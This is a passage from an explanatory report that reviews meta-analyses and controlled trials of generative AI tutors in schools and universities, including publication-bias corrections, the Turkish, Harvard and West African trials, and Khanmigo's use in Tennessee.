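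*Z-Curve Plot* (2025) explains that one sign of this kind of selection is a sudden jump in the number of published studies with results just above the threshold for significance, or just above zero. Another is that small studies tend to report larger effects than big ones.

Statisticians use these traces to estimate what the average would have been without publication bias. In a selection model, they estimate how much less often insignificant results get published and give more weight to the ones that were. If half are missing, each published one counts roughly double. In a regression model, they plot each study's effect against its precision and extend the trend to a perfectly precise study. Both methods can go wrong. For example, effects may be larger in small studies because researchers can give 20 students more attention than 2,000. The regression would then correct for a bias that does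 not exist.

Since no one knows which model is right, some statisticians average them. The best-known version is robust Bayesian meta-analysis, or RoBMA, which František Bartoš helped develop. It combines models that assume publication bias with models that don't, and models that assume a real effect with models that don't, and gives the most weight to those that best predict the data.

Six days after Wang and Fan's paper appeared, Bartoš, Martinková and Wagenmakers (2025) published a reanalysis of its data, *Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals No Evidence for the Effect of ChatGPT*. After they corrected for publication bias, the gains were much smaller and there was no longer evidence that ChatGPT helped at all. Their corrected estimate was 0.37 SD, according to *LLAMA LIMA* (Strohmaier, Bödefeld and colleagues, 2026). That would still be a large effect for a school program, but an estimate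 of that size can be too uncertain to count as evidence. The reanalysis is also limited by the quality of the data Wang and Fan collected.

Bartoš and other colleagues later did the same for the whole field of AI in education in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, using 1,840 effect sizes from 67 meta-analyses. Many of the studies predate ChatGPT. After correction, the average effect fell to 0.196 SD, about a third of the original estimate. Studies from before and after 2023 gave similar results.

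Correcting for publication selection bias normally shrinks effects somewhat. In *Footprint of publication selection bias on meta-analyses in medicine* (2024), Bartoš and colleagues applied this kind of correction to thousands of topics and found that the typical effect fell from 0.37 to 0.26 SD in psychology, from 0.24 to 0.13 in medicine and from 0.20 to 0.07 in economics. Effects in research on AI in education shrank about as much as those in economics, which shrank the most of the fields they studied.

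Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* argues that RoBMA overcorrects estimates of real effects. The method starts from the assumption that large effects are unlikely, which pulls the estimate toward zero, and then averages in models where the effect is exactly zero, which pulls it closer still. So a corrected estimate near zero doesn't prove that a treatment does nothing. According to Code Acts in Education's *The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education*, Bartoš and colleagues think it plausible that AI helps students, but that the studies so far are too poor to support any recommendations.

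### A better review of math

Strohmaier and colleagues, at the University of Education Freiburg, keep a "living" meta-analysis of generative AI in math, updated every two months. They include only studies that tested math performance and had a control group that did not use generative AI. If a study looks implausible, they ask its researchers for an explanation and leave it out if they get no reply. In the November 2026 version, they removed one study whose control group they had misclassified, and another after learning that its researchers had used a different team's data without saying so.

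That version covers 37 studies with 6,061 participants. The average effect is 0.52 SD, with a 95 percent interval from 0.32 to 0.72. An effect of 0.52 SD would move an average student to the 70th percentile. Strohmaier and colleagues found slight evidence against publication bias. Correcting for it with robust Bayesian meta-analysis (RoBMA) lowered the estimate only to 0.50 SD, but widened the interval to between 0.00 and 0.72.

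The data strongly favor a benefit, even though the lower end of that interval is zero. In the RoBMA analysis, the probability that there is an average effect was 96 percent, which leaves 4 percent for the models in which it is exactly zero. A 95 percent interval leaves out only the lowest 2.5 percent, so its lower end falls on zero.

Strohmaier and colleagues also report a much lower corrected estimate, 0.076 SD, from a 2026 meta-analysis of generative AI across science, technology, engineering and math. They suggest that their narrower subject and stricter rules may explain why they found so little bias. They may also have missed some, because 37 studies are not many for detecting bias and they excluded theses and unpublished reports, where disappointing results are most likely to be found.

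The effect depended on how schools used the AI. It averaged 0.68 SD when students used the AI in addition to a teacher, 0.21 SD when neither group had a teacher, and 0.09 SD when only the control group had one. Strohmaier and colleagues take this as support for combining AI with teachers. But the 0.09 SD comes from a comparison with human teaching, so it could mean that the AI taught about as well as a teacher. That estimate is based on only four studies, and its interval runs from −0.35 to 0.52 SD, so a school could not rely on either reading. In the other studies, the AI may also have given students extra help or practice, which is again the media-comparison problem.

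Gains were 0.39 SD after one hour of use and about 0.14 SD larger with each doubling of that time. Studies that randomly assigned individual students averaged a smaller gain than the others, 0.35 SD, but the evidence that study design affected the gains was weak.

The review cannot show how much of the gain would appear on a broad test. Strohmaier and colleagues compared studies on 13 characteristics, but not on the type of test, and they note that few studies so far have used standardized math tests. Only three of the 74 results came from delayed tests. The average gain of 0.52 SD is also about the same as in earlier meta-analyses of digital tools in math (0.55) and of visualizations (0.50). Generative AI may be a good way to help students with math, but these figures give no reason to think it is better than the alternatives.

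### Programming: more work done, but not more learned

*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) separates what programmers get done with AI from what students learn. In 14 studies of productivity, AI assistance improved measures such as task completion time by an average of 0.33 SD. In 10 studies of learning, with 1,069 students, AI assistance raised exam scores by an average of only 0.14 SD (95 percent interval −0.18 to 0.47).

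AI may still affect how well people learn to program, since the interval includes both a noticeable loss and a gain that would be large for a school program. But the estimate of 0.14 SD is far below 0.87 SD, and even it is not purely a measure of unassisted skill, because three of the 10 studies let the AI group use AI in the exam. Allowing this made a significant difference to the results.

Effects in the productivity studies also differed by setting. The average was 0.73 SD in laboratory experiments, which usually involve short, well-defined tasks, but 0.19 SD in companies and 0.01 SD in open-source projects. The company and open-source effects were not statistically significant. Learning studies could have a similar problem if a chatbot helps with one carefully planned lesson but helps less over a school year.

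Defenders of AI tutors can fairly point out that the studies Deng and colleagues reviewed, which all appeared by August 2024, used far weaker chatbots than those of late 2026. Better models make fewer mistakes and can follow more of a student's reasoning, but they can also do more of the student's homework. The reviews have not yet shown that better models teach more. In the math review, the average effect was 0.52 SD for 2023 technology, 0.40 for 2024 and 0.74 for 2025, but the evidence for any trend was inconclusive.

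### What an average can tell a school

The pooled studies used ChatGPT to teach in different ways. In some it corrected grammar, in others it suggested changes to an essay, and in others it acted as a tutor. In 2026, Patrick O'Neill audited 14 meta-analyses of AI in education and found serious faults in all of them. He criticizes reviewers for treating the technology as a single program. Tuomi calls the numerical results of Deng's review "meaningless" because the studies in it differ so much.

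An average can still show whether a type of tool has tended to help, and a careful one like the math review gives schools some reason to try generative AI alongside a teacher. It also helps readers recognize extreme claims. A company that promises a gain of 1 SD in math is promising about twice the average gain in studies that already used mostly short programs and immediate tests.

An average is much less useful for predicting what will happen in a particular school. In the math review, the true effects of different studies vary with a standard deviation of about 0.42. If they follow a bell curve, 95 percent of them lie between −0.3 and 1.3 SD, and about one in nine is negative. For AI in education as a whole, Bartoš and colleagues calculate that the effect in a new study could be anywhere from −1.5 to 1.9 SD. A head teacher who knows only the average cannot tell whether a particular chatbot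 will be among the best or will leave students worse off.

If any individual studies resemble what a school plans to do, they are more useful to it than the average. For example, a school that wants to add a chatbot to its algebra lessons needs results from students of about the same age who also had a teacher, were compared with students doing similar practice, and took the test without AI.

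## What do controlled trials of generative AI tutors show?

In controlled trials, generative AI tutors have raised scores on unassisted tests by about 0.2 standard deviations on average. The results range from a large gain in a Harvard physics course to a loss at a Turkish high school where students could ask a chatbot for the answers. Many of the gains came from lessons that teachers or researchers had planned around the AI. Few researchers retested the students later.

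Good trials are still rare. In *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026) reviewed a Stanford collection of more than 800 papers and found 20 with strong causal evidence. None of the 20 measured effects on students in American schools. Much of the wider research studied adults or looked only at short-term results. The count dates from October 2025, so it excludes several trials from 2026.

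Contractor and Reyes applied stricter criteria to studies of school and university students. They included only randomized trials that had at least 50 participants, compared AI with no AI, and tested all participants without AI. Across the 14 trials that qualified, the average effect was 0.19 SD (95 percent confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29), which would move an average student to the 58th percentile. Most averages from reviews of ChatGPT studies are far higher. Even 0.19 SD may be too high, because some of the largest gains come from small trials with medical and dental students, such as a gain of 0.52 SD among 70 students in Cyprus.

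### A chatbot that gives answers

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known trial that found harm. Nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey took part in the fall of 2023. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, they were in grades 9 to 11 and had four 90-minute sessions on math topics from their course.

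Each session began with practice problems, for which all students could use their textbook and notes. One group also had GPT Base, a chatbot much like ChatGPT, and another had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but gave hints instead of answers. The control group had no AI. Everyone then took an exam without AI, books or notes.

| | Practice score, compared with control | Exam score, compared with control | Exam effect |
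|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower | −0.19 SD |
| Hint-giving version | 127% higher | about the same | −0.01 SD |

Contractor and Reyes converted the results to effect sizes. A loss of 0.19 SD would move an average student down to the 42nd percentile. The 17 percent loss is relative to the control group's average score. Based on the standard deviation that Contractor and Reyes give, it is about five points out of 100, from an average of just over 30.

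The most likely explanation is that students let the chatbot do the work. The paper's first draft, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports that students often asked the plain chatbot for solutions and copied them. With the hint-giving version, they more often asked for help or tried their own answers. Students who copied did not think they had learned any less. Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* adds that even high achievers overestimated how much they had learned with AI, so schools can't rely on students to notice the problem.

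But the plain chatbot also got only half of the problems right and used a wrong method 42 percent of the time, according to The Hechinger Report. The researchers had given the hint-giving version the correct solutions, so the two versions differed in accuracy as well as in how they helped. Wrong explanations may have caused some of the harm. Models from late 2026 would make far fewer mistakes in high school math, which would remove that possible cause but also give students more reason to copy answers.

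Students who used the hint-giving version scored 127 percent higher than the control group on the practice problems. They avoided the loss on the exam, but did no better than the control group, who had worked from a textbook. Perhaps the hints spared them the hardest part of each problem, such as choosing a method, or perhaps the control group learned as much from struggling. A company that published only the practice scores could have advertised the 127 percent increase even though the tutor did not improve exam results.

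The trial is weaker evidence about long-term harm because the exam came right after practice and the sessions covered only about 15 percent of the term's material. Students who copied solutions might have caught up later, or fallen further behind if they did the same with all their homework.

### Do hints work better than answers?

A 2023 programming trial by Kazemitabaar and colleagues also found a large gap between assisted and unassisted work. Over ten sessions, 69 beginners aged 10 to 17 learned Python. Those with an AI code generator did 1.67 SD better during training than those without one, but scored 0.05 SD lower on a test without it, effectively no difference.

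AI help may also make students less persistent. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes three experiments by Liu and colleagues in which AI improved people's performance in math and reading, but they were less persistent and did worse when they later worked without it. People who had asked the AI for hints scored 0.29 SD higher on unassisted problems than those who had asked for answers. However, participants chose what to ask for, and those who asked for hints may have been more eager to learn.

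The same problem affects the most striking result in Contractor and Reyes's own experiment. A research assistant read the chat logs of the undergraduates who used AI to study and write an essay. About 61 percent used it only to help with their own work, for example by explaining concepts, and 9 percent used it only to do the work for them. Most of the rest did both.

| Difference from the control group | Essay written with AI available | Essay a week later, no AI | Test a week later, no AI |
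|---|---|---|---|
| Used AI for explanations and feedback | 0.09 SD | 0.23 SD | 0.24 SD |
| Had AI do the work | 1.50 SD | −0.14 SD | −0.24 SD |

Students who had the AI do the work handed in much better essays, but their advantage was gone a week later. This fits the result from Turkey, but this group of students probably numbered fewer than ten, and their later losses are too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

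Better evidence comes from experiments in which researchers randomly assigned students to different ways of using the same AI. Contractor and Reyes found six such experiments. In four, students learned more when researchers steered them away from simply taking answers. The gains were 0.18 SD in Turkey, 0.13 to 0.14 SD when students had to take notes, 0.22 SD with written guidance, and 0.78 SD when engineering students followed a structured series of prompts.

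The other two trials found no such benefit. At the Technical University of Munich, Bassner and colleagues gave programming students a step-by-step AI tutor, ordinary ChatGPT, or no AI. Both tools helped with a Java exercise, but neither group learned more than the students without AI. At the University of Nottingham, Franco and colleagues taught 572 students some Esperanto. Written advice on learning with ChatGPT led students to paste in fewer questions but did not raise their exam scores.

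AI tutors that give hints are therefore usually better than those that give answers, but they can still fail to improve on having no AI. In Turkey, Munich and Nottingham, students with the more careful version of the tutor scored 0.01 to 0.12 SD lower than the control group, differences small enough to be due to chance. Restricting access to the tutor doesn't always help either. In a Berlin experiment with 334 economics students, those who could use an AI tutor throughout the session gained 0.34 SD, while those who had to read alone for the first ten minutes gained 0.13 SD.

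### The Harvard physics trial

*AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), by Gregory Kestin, Kelly Miller and colleagues, reports the most impressive result against a strong alternative. The study tested an AI tutor with 194 students in an introductory physics course at Harvard. Half of the students took one lesson with the tutor at home while the others took it in an active-learning class, and they swapped for a second lesson. Both versions covered the same material. Students learned considerably more with the AI tutor, and in less time.

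The control condition was unusually hard to outperform. In an active-learning class, students solve and discuss problems instead of listening to a lecture, and instructors had refined this course over many years. Miller told the Harvard Gazette (*Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled*, 2024) that the result was "shocking, and super exciting" because the course was already so well taught.

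However, the Harvard tutor was very different from an ordinary chatbot. The researchers had planned the lessons and put worked solutions in its instructions, so it did not have to solve the physics problems itself. This makes errors less likely, but someone has to prepare every lesson. The trial tested a chatbot delivering well-prepared material, so teachers have little reason to expect the same gain from a chatbot without it.

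Students in the AI group also worked at home and at their own pace rather than the pace of a class, which might explain some of the gain. A third group given an online lesson with the same problems and solutions but no chatbot would have been useful, since good explanations alone may account for much of the benefit of older tutoring programs.

Students in the Harvard physics trial took a test right after each lesson, and it covered only what the lesson had taught. Each student had only two lessons, so the trial can't show whether the tutor would still hold students' attention in the tenth week. Harvard physics students are also probably better than most at working alone.

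The researchers suggest using AI tutors to introduce new material before class, which would leave class time for harder problems and group work. The University of Virginia's *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning in Introductory Physics* interprets the trial the same way and finds no reason to abandon active learning. This interpretation is sensible, but the trial did not test AI tutoring before class combined with active learning in class.

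### Trials in West African schools

In *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, a World Bank study, De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025) tested an after-school English program in Benin City, Nigeria. Students aged about 15 at nine public schools could volunteer, and a lottery decided who got a place. Those selected could attend twelve 90-minute sessions over six weeks, where they worked in pairs with Microsoft Copilot, then powered by GPT-4. A teacher kept students on task and gave them an opening prompt for each session that asked the chatbot to act as a tutor.

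The program raised English scores by 0.24 SD on a test written for the study. The paper's headline figure of 0.31 SD is less useful because it includes questions about AI and digital skills. The gain of 0.21 SD on the schools' own English exam, which covered the whole year's work, is more convincing.

The control group had no extra sessions, so students in the program were offered up to 18 more hours of English as well as a chatbot. Those hours might also have helped with just a teacher and a workbook. The final test was missed by 36 percent of students with a place in the program and 50 percent of the control group. De Simone and colleagues still found a benefit when they made cautious assumptions about the missing students. When they left out the largest school, the overall effect fell from 0.31 to 0.16 SD.

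"From Chalkboards to Chatbots" also forecasts the effect of a longer program, but this forecast is much less reliable than its six-week result. Each day of attendance raised scores by about 0.031 SD, and the paper multiplies this by the 72 sessions in a school year to get 2.2 SD, more than Bloom claimed for human tutors. It gives lower forecasts of 1.2 and 1.55 SD for students who miss sessions. All three forecasts assume that the last session of the year would teach as much as the early ones. Six weeks of data cannot establish that, and older tutoring software did worse in studies that lasted a full school year than in shorter ones.

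The trial in Sierra Leone had a better control condition. In *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), Google's LearnLM team and the charity Fab AI randomly chose half of 48 math classrooms to use Gemini's Guided Learning, a mode that mostly asks questions instead of giving solutions. These classes used it in about half of their normal math lessons for eight weeks, so it added no teaching time. Teachers in both groups had the same one-day training.

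Teachers introduced each lesson and wrote starting prompts. Students then worked with Gemini in pairs before a class discussion. An outside company, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote and ran the tests. The gain was 0.258 SD, but with only 48 classrooms the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49 SD, so the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice the published figure. According to the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, a public record of economics trials, the final analysis covered 1,423 of the 1,763 students who had enrolled.

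Students used Gemini as the designers hoped, trying to get direct answers in only 5 percent of conversations. Gemini gave a solution in 2.1 percent of its messages. The contrast with Turkey suggests that a tutor built to ask questions can prevent much of the copying when a teacher leads the lesson. But the treatment classes also got tablets or computers, pair work and a new lesson structure, and the research team says the teachers' contribution was as essential as Gemini's.

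Stronger students gained more in both countries. In Sierra Leone, the effect rose by 0.195 standard deviations (SD) for each additional SD in a student's starting score. A student who began one SD above average would gain about 0.45 SD, while one who began one SD below would gain only about 0.06 SD. The LearnLM team suspects that motivation and difficulties with reading or computers limited weaker students' gains. AI tutors that rely on written conversation may be least useful to the students who most need a tutor.

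De Simone and colleagues describe a trial in Ghana in which Henkel and colleagues (2024) tested Rori, an AI math tutor that students could use through a messaging app without a teacher's direction. Students had a phone for one hour a week and gained 0.36 SD compared with students who had no access. This suggests that a teacher need not lead every session, but part of the gain may have come from the extra math practice these students got.

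### AI working with human tutors

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a seven-week trial by Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, a British math platform, with 165 students aged 13 to 15 in five UK schools. Students got help when they answered the first question in a unit wrong. For 91 of them, this was a pre-written hint for their particular mistake. The other 74 got an online chat, which was randomly assigned each time to either a human tutor writing alone or one starting from drafts by LearnLM, a version of Gemini trained for teaching. Human tutors checked everything the AI wrote.

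The tutors approved 76.4 percent of the AI's 3,617 drafts unchanged or after changing only one or two characters. They found five factual errors and nothing harmful. The platform helped the AI considerably by giving it the question, the wrong answer and an explanation of the likely misconception.

| Help after a wrong answer | Correct on a second try | Correct on any later question in the unit | Correct on the first question of the next unit |
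|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-written hint | 65.4% | 86.8% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 94.9% | 60.7% |
| AI drafts checked by a human tutor | 93.0% | 95.4% | 66.2% |

The last column is the best measure of learning because students answered a new question before getting any help with it. The human tutors' lead over hints shrank from 26 percentage points on the second try to less than five on the new question. Much of what students can do right after a tutor's explanation does not carry over to the next topic.

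Students who had the AI's drafts were 5.5 percentage points more likely to get the new question right than those with a human tutor alone. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from −1.4 to 12.4 points, so the AI-assisted chats could have been slightly worse. The advantage over pre-written hints was ten points, and it was much more certain.

The LearnLM trial supports the claim that AI can draft good messages for tutors who know when to overrule it. Stanford SCALE's *Two Emerging Strategies for Using AI in Tutoring* goes further and concludes that AI can be a reliable teaching tool "on its own", which the trial did not test. Tutors changed about a quarter of LearnLM's messages, most often because its questions were going on too long for the student. One tutor said that students "just got frustrated" and lost interest. Without a tutor to step in, some of them might have stopped working.

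Tutor CoPilot, developed at Stanford, advises human tutors during sessions but leaves them in charge. Researchers randomly chose which tutors would have it, and those tutors' students were 4 percentage points more likely to master a math topic, according to De Simone and colleagues. Fesler and colleagues report that this kind of AI support can help less experienced and lower-rated tutors most. This could be valuable to large tutoring programs, which struggle to find enough strong tutors.

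Eedi has since run a larger trial with 1,525 students in ten schools, whom it planned to follow for 12 weeks (Eedi, *Launched*). One group gets practice questions and videos, one gets a human tutor, and two get an AI tutor whose messages a human checks. Only one of the AI tutors has information about the student's past work. Eedi expected results in summer 2026, but they do not seem to be out yet.

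The new trial should resolve several objections to the first one, because each student stays in the same group throughout and the main outcome is a standardized test, STAR Maths. But according to the plan in the AEA RCT Registry, *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026), the trial has only a 59 percent chance of detecting a 0.1 SD difference between the two AI tutors. A gain of that size would be typical of school programs, so a null result would not show that information about the student is useless. Eedi plans another trial for 2026–27 with about 5,900 students, according to J-PAL's *Bridging the Gap*.

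### Who starts the conversation, and when the test comes

The main trials differ in so many ways that their effect sizes don't rank the tutors:

| Trial | Who started the conversation | What the control group did | Effect without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey, plain chatbot | Student | Same problems with textbook and notes | −0.19 SD |
| Turkey, hints | Student | Same problems with textbook and notes | −0.01 SD |
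| Contractor and Reyes | Student | Same task with web search | 0.21 SD after a week |
| Harvard | Student, in a prepared lesson | Active-learning class | Large gain |
| Ghana | Student | No access to the tutor | 0.36 SD |
| Nigeria | Teacher | No extra sessions | 0.24 SD |
| Sierra Leone | Teacher | Ordinary math lessons | 0.26 SD |
| Eedi, first trial | Platform, after a wrong answer | Human tutor alone | 5.5 points more correct |

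Students who have to start the conversation must recognize that they need help and ask a useful question, which many don't do even with a human tutor. A teacher's prompt or an automatic chat after a mistake removes that difficulty, and the trials that used either had encouraging results. But students also gained in Ghana and in Contractor and Reyes's experiment, where they could decide what to ask. Contractor and Reyes paid students partly for correct test answers, which gave them an incentive that homework often lacks to learn the material as well as finish the essay.

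How long students work may matter too. Contractor and Reyes describe a study of Chinese secondary students by Strömberg and colleagues (2026). The loss in exam scores from using AI was concentrated among students who finished their homework fastest, while AI users who spent as much time on homework as other students scored equally well. Because the study compared students who behaved differently, this doesn't establish that time spent caused the difference, but it fits the idea that AI does most harm when it replaces practice.

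Little is known about how long the gains last. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, the test-score gain had shrunk after a week and was no longer statistically significant at the five percent level. The trials in Turkey, Nigeria and Sierra Leone and at Harvard measured learning at the end of a session or program, so they don't show whether students were still ahead later.

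## What happens when schools hand AI tutors to ordinary students?

Most students hardly use AI tutors. The trials that found large gains usually tested an AI tutor in lessons that a teacher or researcher had planned. Schools that buy an AI tutor are more likely to give students a login and some time to use it. In the largest American trial of this approach, math scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, but students seldom consulted the AI, and ordinary practice software could explain the gain. Young children in two reading trials used an AI tutor for only a few minutes a week. Grades fell in University of Maryland courses that offered an AI tutor, but so few students used it that it is very unlikely to be the cause.

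School systems are making decisions about AI before better evidence is available. According to Accelerate's *Classroom AI Is Finally Being Put to the Test* (2026), Miami-Dade has given Google's Gemini to more than 105,000 high school students, while New York City and Los Angeles have moved to restrict generative AI in classrooms.

### Two years of Khanmigo in Tennessee

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a trial in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, over the 2024–25 and 2025–26 school years. The schools already ran daily remedial math sessions of 25 to 40 minutes, in groups of about four to eight, for students below grade level. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions on Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo. The other grades kept their usual mix of teacher-led practice, worksheets and other math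 software. The trial had 53 clusters, each consisting of one grade in one school, with 28 in the program and 25 outside it.

The software chose exercises for each student based on recent scores on MAP, a test the district gives three times a year. Students could open Khanmigo in a chat window from the exercise page. It gave hints and asked questions but would not give answers.

Students in the program practiced for an average of 30 minutes a week, about as much as Khan Academy recommends. This is far more than most students do when practice is voluntary. The typical American user of Khan Academy logs only a few hours a year. The timetable allowed more than two hours a week, but assemblies, testing and staff absences took up much of it.

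| | Practice per student | Gain across everyone assigned to the program | Estimated gain from a full year in the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 5.7 hours | 0.02 SD | 0.02 SD |
| Second year | 10.8 hours | 0.08 SD | 0.14 SD |
| Both years combined | | 0.06 SD per year | 0.09 SD per year |

The extra practice may explain the better second-year results, but both estimates are so uncertain that the difference could be due to chance. The second-year gain was 0.08 SD, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about zero to 0.17 SD.

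The last column includes the 0.14 SD that Khan prefers to quote. Students left the remedial sessions when their scores improved, so the researchers kept them in the analysis to avoid excluding many of the students the program had helped most. Students in the program grades spent roughly 40 percent of the second year outside the sessions, so the researchers then scaled up the overall gain to estimate the effect of a full year of participation.

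This calculation assumes that the program did nothing for students after they left. If they kept some of the benefit, the effect of a full year is smaller than 0.14 SD. Khan suggests the effect could have been larger if the fastest-improving students had stayed, but the trial provides no evidence for that. The same calculation for both years gives 0.09 SD.

Khan Academy charged about $15 per student per year for the program, far less than the $1,200 version of human tutoring that Bhatt and colleagues tested, which raised scores by a similar 0.085 SD. However, the $15 covers only the software license. The district was already paying teachers to run the sessions, and the research team provided support that another district might not get. A school without remedial sessions would have to find both the staff and the time for them.

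MAP scores may also overstate the program's benefits, because the software used them to decide what students should practice. Oreopoulos and Low had registered Tennessee's state math test as a second main outcome, which would show whether the gains extend to a test with no link to the software. They did not yet have final results from it in August 2026.

### What students wrote to Khanmigo

Almost every student tried Khanmigo, but few made a habit of using it. Oreopoulos and Low matched 563 students' messages from the second year to their practice records. Although 96 percent wrote to the tutor at least once, the median student did so on only a third of the days they practiced. Even in exercise sessions where they got something wrong, when a tutor should be most useful, the median student contacted Khanmigo only 17 percent of the time.

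The researchers sorted the messages into five kinds, counting a click on a suggested prompt as a message:

| Kind of message | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Short answer to a question from Khanmigo | 39.4% | A number with no explanation |
| Click on a suggested prompt | 24.2% | "Help me check my answer" |
| Question about math or a step of reasoning | 14.5% | Asking what "perpendicular" means |
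| Minimal effort | 12.6% | "idk", or a request for the answer |
| Off topic | 9.3% | Asking for an essay on the history of pizza |

The short answers are hard to interpret because Khanmigo asks many questions, and a student who types "48" in reply may be thinking hard or guessing. The 14.5 percent figure is therefore a fair estimate of how often students put a question or an explanation into words, but a low estimate of how often they were reasoning about math.

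VanLehn's review of recorded tutoring found that students don't ask human tutors many questions either. But a human tutor who sees a student get stuck can start talking, while Khanmigo mostly waited for the student to write. Struggling students are the least likely to ask for help unprompted, and all the students in these sessions were below grade level.

### How much did the AI contribute?

The trial cannot isolate the effect of Khanmigo because no group used Khan Academy without it. Students in the program got new exercises, a new way of choosing them and an AI tutor together. The exercises could have produced the entire gain, or the tutor could have increased or even reduced it.

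The best clue to whether the AI tutor raised scores comes from research on Khan Academy without AI. Eames and colleagues (2026) estimated that an hour of practice raises MAP scores by 0.0047 SD on average, and by 0.0086 SD in the classrooms where students mastered new skills most efficiently. At those rates, the 10.8 hours that students practiced in the second year would raise scores by 0.05 to 0.09 SD. The actual gain was 0.08 SD. Oreopoulos and Low write that all of the achievement data can be explained without the AI tutor.

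Khanmigo may still have helped a little. The Tennessee result is near the top of the range, even though Eames and colleagues found that weaker students gain less from each hour. But teachers supervised the Tennessee sessions, and their supervision could explain the high result instead.

Among students in the program, Oreopoulos and Low also found that those who mastered more skills each week improved more on MAP. Students who chatted more with Khanmigo improved slightly more too, but not when compared with students who had mastered the same number of skills. This is weak evidence against the tutor, because if chatting helps students master skills, that comparison hides the benefit.

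The Khanmigo trial found no sign of an extra benefit from AI, but it could not have detected a small one. The headline of Barshay (2026), *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either*, is right about how little students used the tutor, but the article's statement that the trial found "no extra benefits from AI" is too strong.

Khan accepts that students used Khanmigo infrequently and says Khan Academy had noticed this too. He reads the study as attributing this to students' reluctance to seek help and an interface that relied on them to ask for it, not to any limit on what Khanmigo could do. Khan Academy has since rebuilt its classroom product to make the tutor part of practice, and all its partner districts are due to use the new version in 2026–27.

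The redesign is sensible, but a smaller change of this kind had already failed. In late January 2026, Khan Academy began opening Khanmigo's window automatically soon after the exercise page loaded. Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable increase in the share of sessions in which students wrote to it. The new version goes further, but the trial ended before schools got it. Oreopoulos and Low also leave open whether students would have talked more with a tutor that could speak or remember them, so Khanmigo's limits may be part of the problem.

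### A direct test of adding AI

A second experiment in the same district did separate the effect of the AI from that of the practice software. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues built a math platform called NUMI and tested it with more than 6,000 middle school students during one class period in March 2026 (*Making AI Tutoring Productive*, 2026). When students logged in, the software randomly gave each student a version with an AI tutor or an otherwise identical version without one. Both had videos, practice problems, immediate feedback and worked solutions. The AI version also encouraged students to use the tutor and guided them through their mistakes.

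The software also randomly assigned half the students a mastery rule, which required them to watch at least a minute of video and get three questions in a row right before moving on. The researchers hoped this would give students a reason to use the AI properly, since copying an answer would not help with the next question.

On its own, the mastery rule made students work more but did not clearly help them learn more. They attempted about 4.6 more questions in the first exercise, and the share who got three in a row right rose by 29 percentage points, but they did no better on a short test a week later. Software that presents mastery during practice as lasting knowledge may therefore be misleading.

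The AI made students slower and more accurate. They completed about one fewer question in the first exercise and spent 1.6 minutes longer on each question. After a mistake, they were more likely to get their next attempt right and needed fewer attempts to reach a correct answer.

The benefit a week later was small. Among students with the mastery rule, those with the AI did about three percentage points better on a question of the kind they had practiced in the first exercise. That is roughly how much students gained from practicing the topic at all, so it would be a respectable gain for part of one lesson, but it was the most favorable of several results and only marginally significant. The AI made essentially no difference on a similar question from a topic they had not practiced.

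The NUMI experiment is still more informative about AI than the two-year trial, because both of its groups had the same software. It suggests that an AI tutor can add something when students have a reason to use it. But the experiment covered only a single lesson, so it cannot show whether students would keep using the tutor all year.

### Reading tutors that children rarely opened

The students in *One Click Away* did practice, but two trials of an AI reading tutor had trouble getting students to do so. In *Access is Not Enough*, Robinson, Gormley and colleagues (2026) studied elementary schoolchildren in two districts, most of them from poor families. All the children had the AI tutor and were supposed to use it for at least two 30-minute sessions a week. The researchers randomly assigned some to small groups with a human helper, who encouraged them and fixed technical problems but did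 not teach reading.

| | After-school program | During the school day |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 174, in grades 1 to 5 | 181, in grades 1 to 3 |
| Helpers | Program staff | Middle school students |
| Children without a helper who ever used the tutor | 61% | 53% |
| Average use without a helper | 2.2 minutes a week | 5.2 minutes a week |
| Extra use with a helper | 1 minute a week | 4.4 minutes a week |
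| Stories read per week, without and with a helper | 0.28 and 0.48 | 1.14 and 2.06 |

The company that made the tutor had said that children typically need to use it for at least 30 minutes a week to benefit. Average use in both districts was far below that, mainly because most children logged on in only four or five weeks of trials that lasted 14 to 31 weeks. In the weeks when they did log on, children spent an average of 13 minutes with the tutor in one district and 26 in the other.

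Children with a helper read 71 to 80 percent more stories, even though each session set aside about ten minutes for a chat at the start and a few more for reflection at the end. But over the whole trial they spent about 22 extra minutes with the tutor in one district and 98 in the other, and reading scores did not improve.

These results provide little evidence about whether the AI tutor can teach reading. Every child had access to it, so the trials measured only what the helpers added, and the helpers added very little practice. Carly Robinson, who led the study, said in Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem*, "We never really got close enough to the dosage needed to find out."

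Nobody knows why so many children never logged on. They may have found the tutor dull, or adults may have used the sessions for something else. Helpers did not make children more likely to log on at least once, which suggests that some of the obstacles had little to do with motivation. According to Chalkbeat, Robinson pointed out that if teachers redirected the time, the children may have spent it on something worthwhile.

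Among children without a helper, those who used the tutor were more likely to have high scores already and less likely to be in special education. A school that bought the tutor for struggling readers would mostly have helped children who were not struggling.

### The 5 percent problem

Developers of educational software have faced this difficulty for years. Laurence Holt named it "the 5 percent problem" in a 2024 Education Next article. Barshay explains that a program may work very well for students who use it as recommended, but as a rule of thumb only about 5 percent do.

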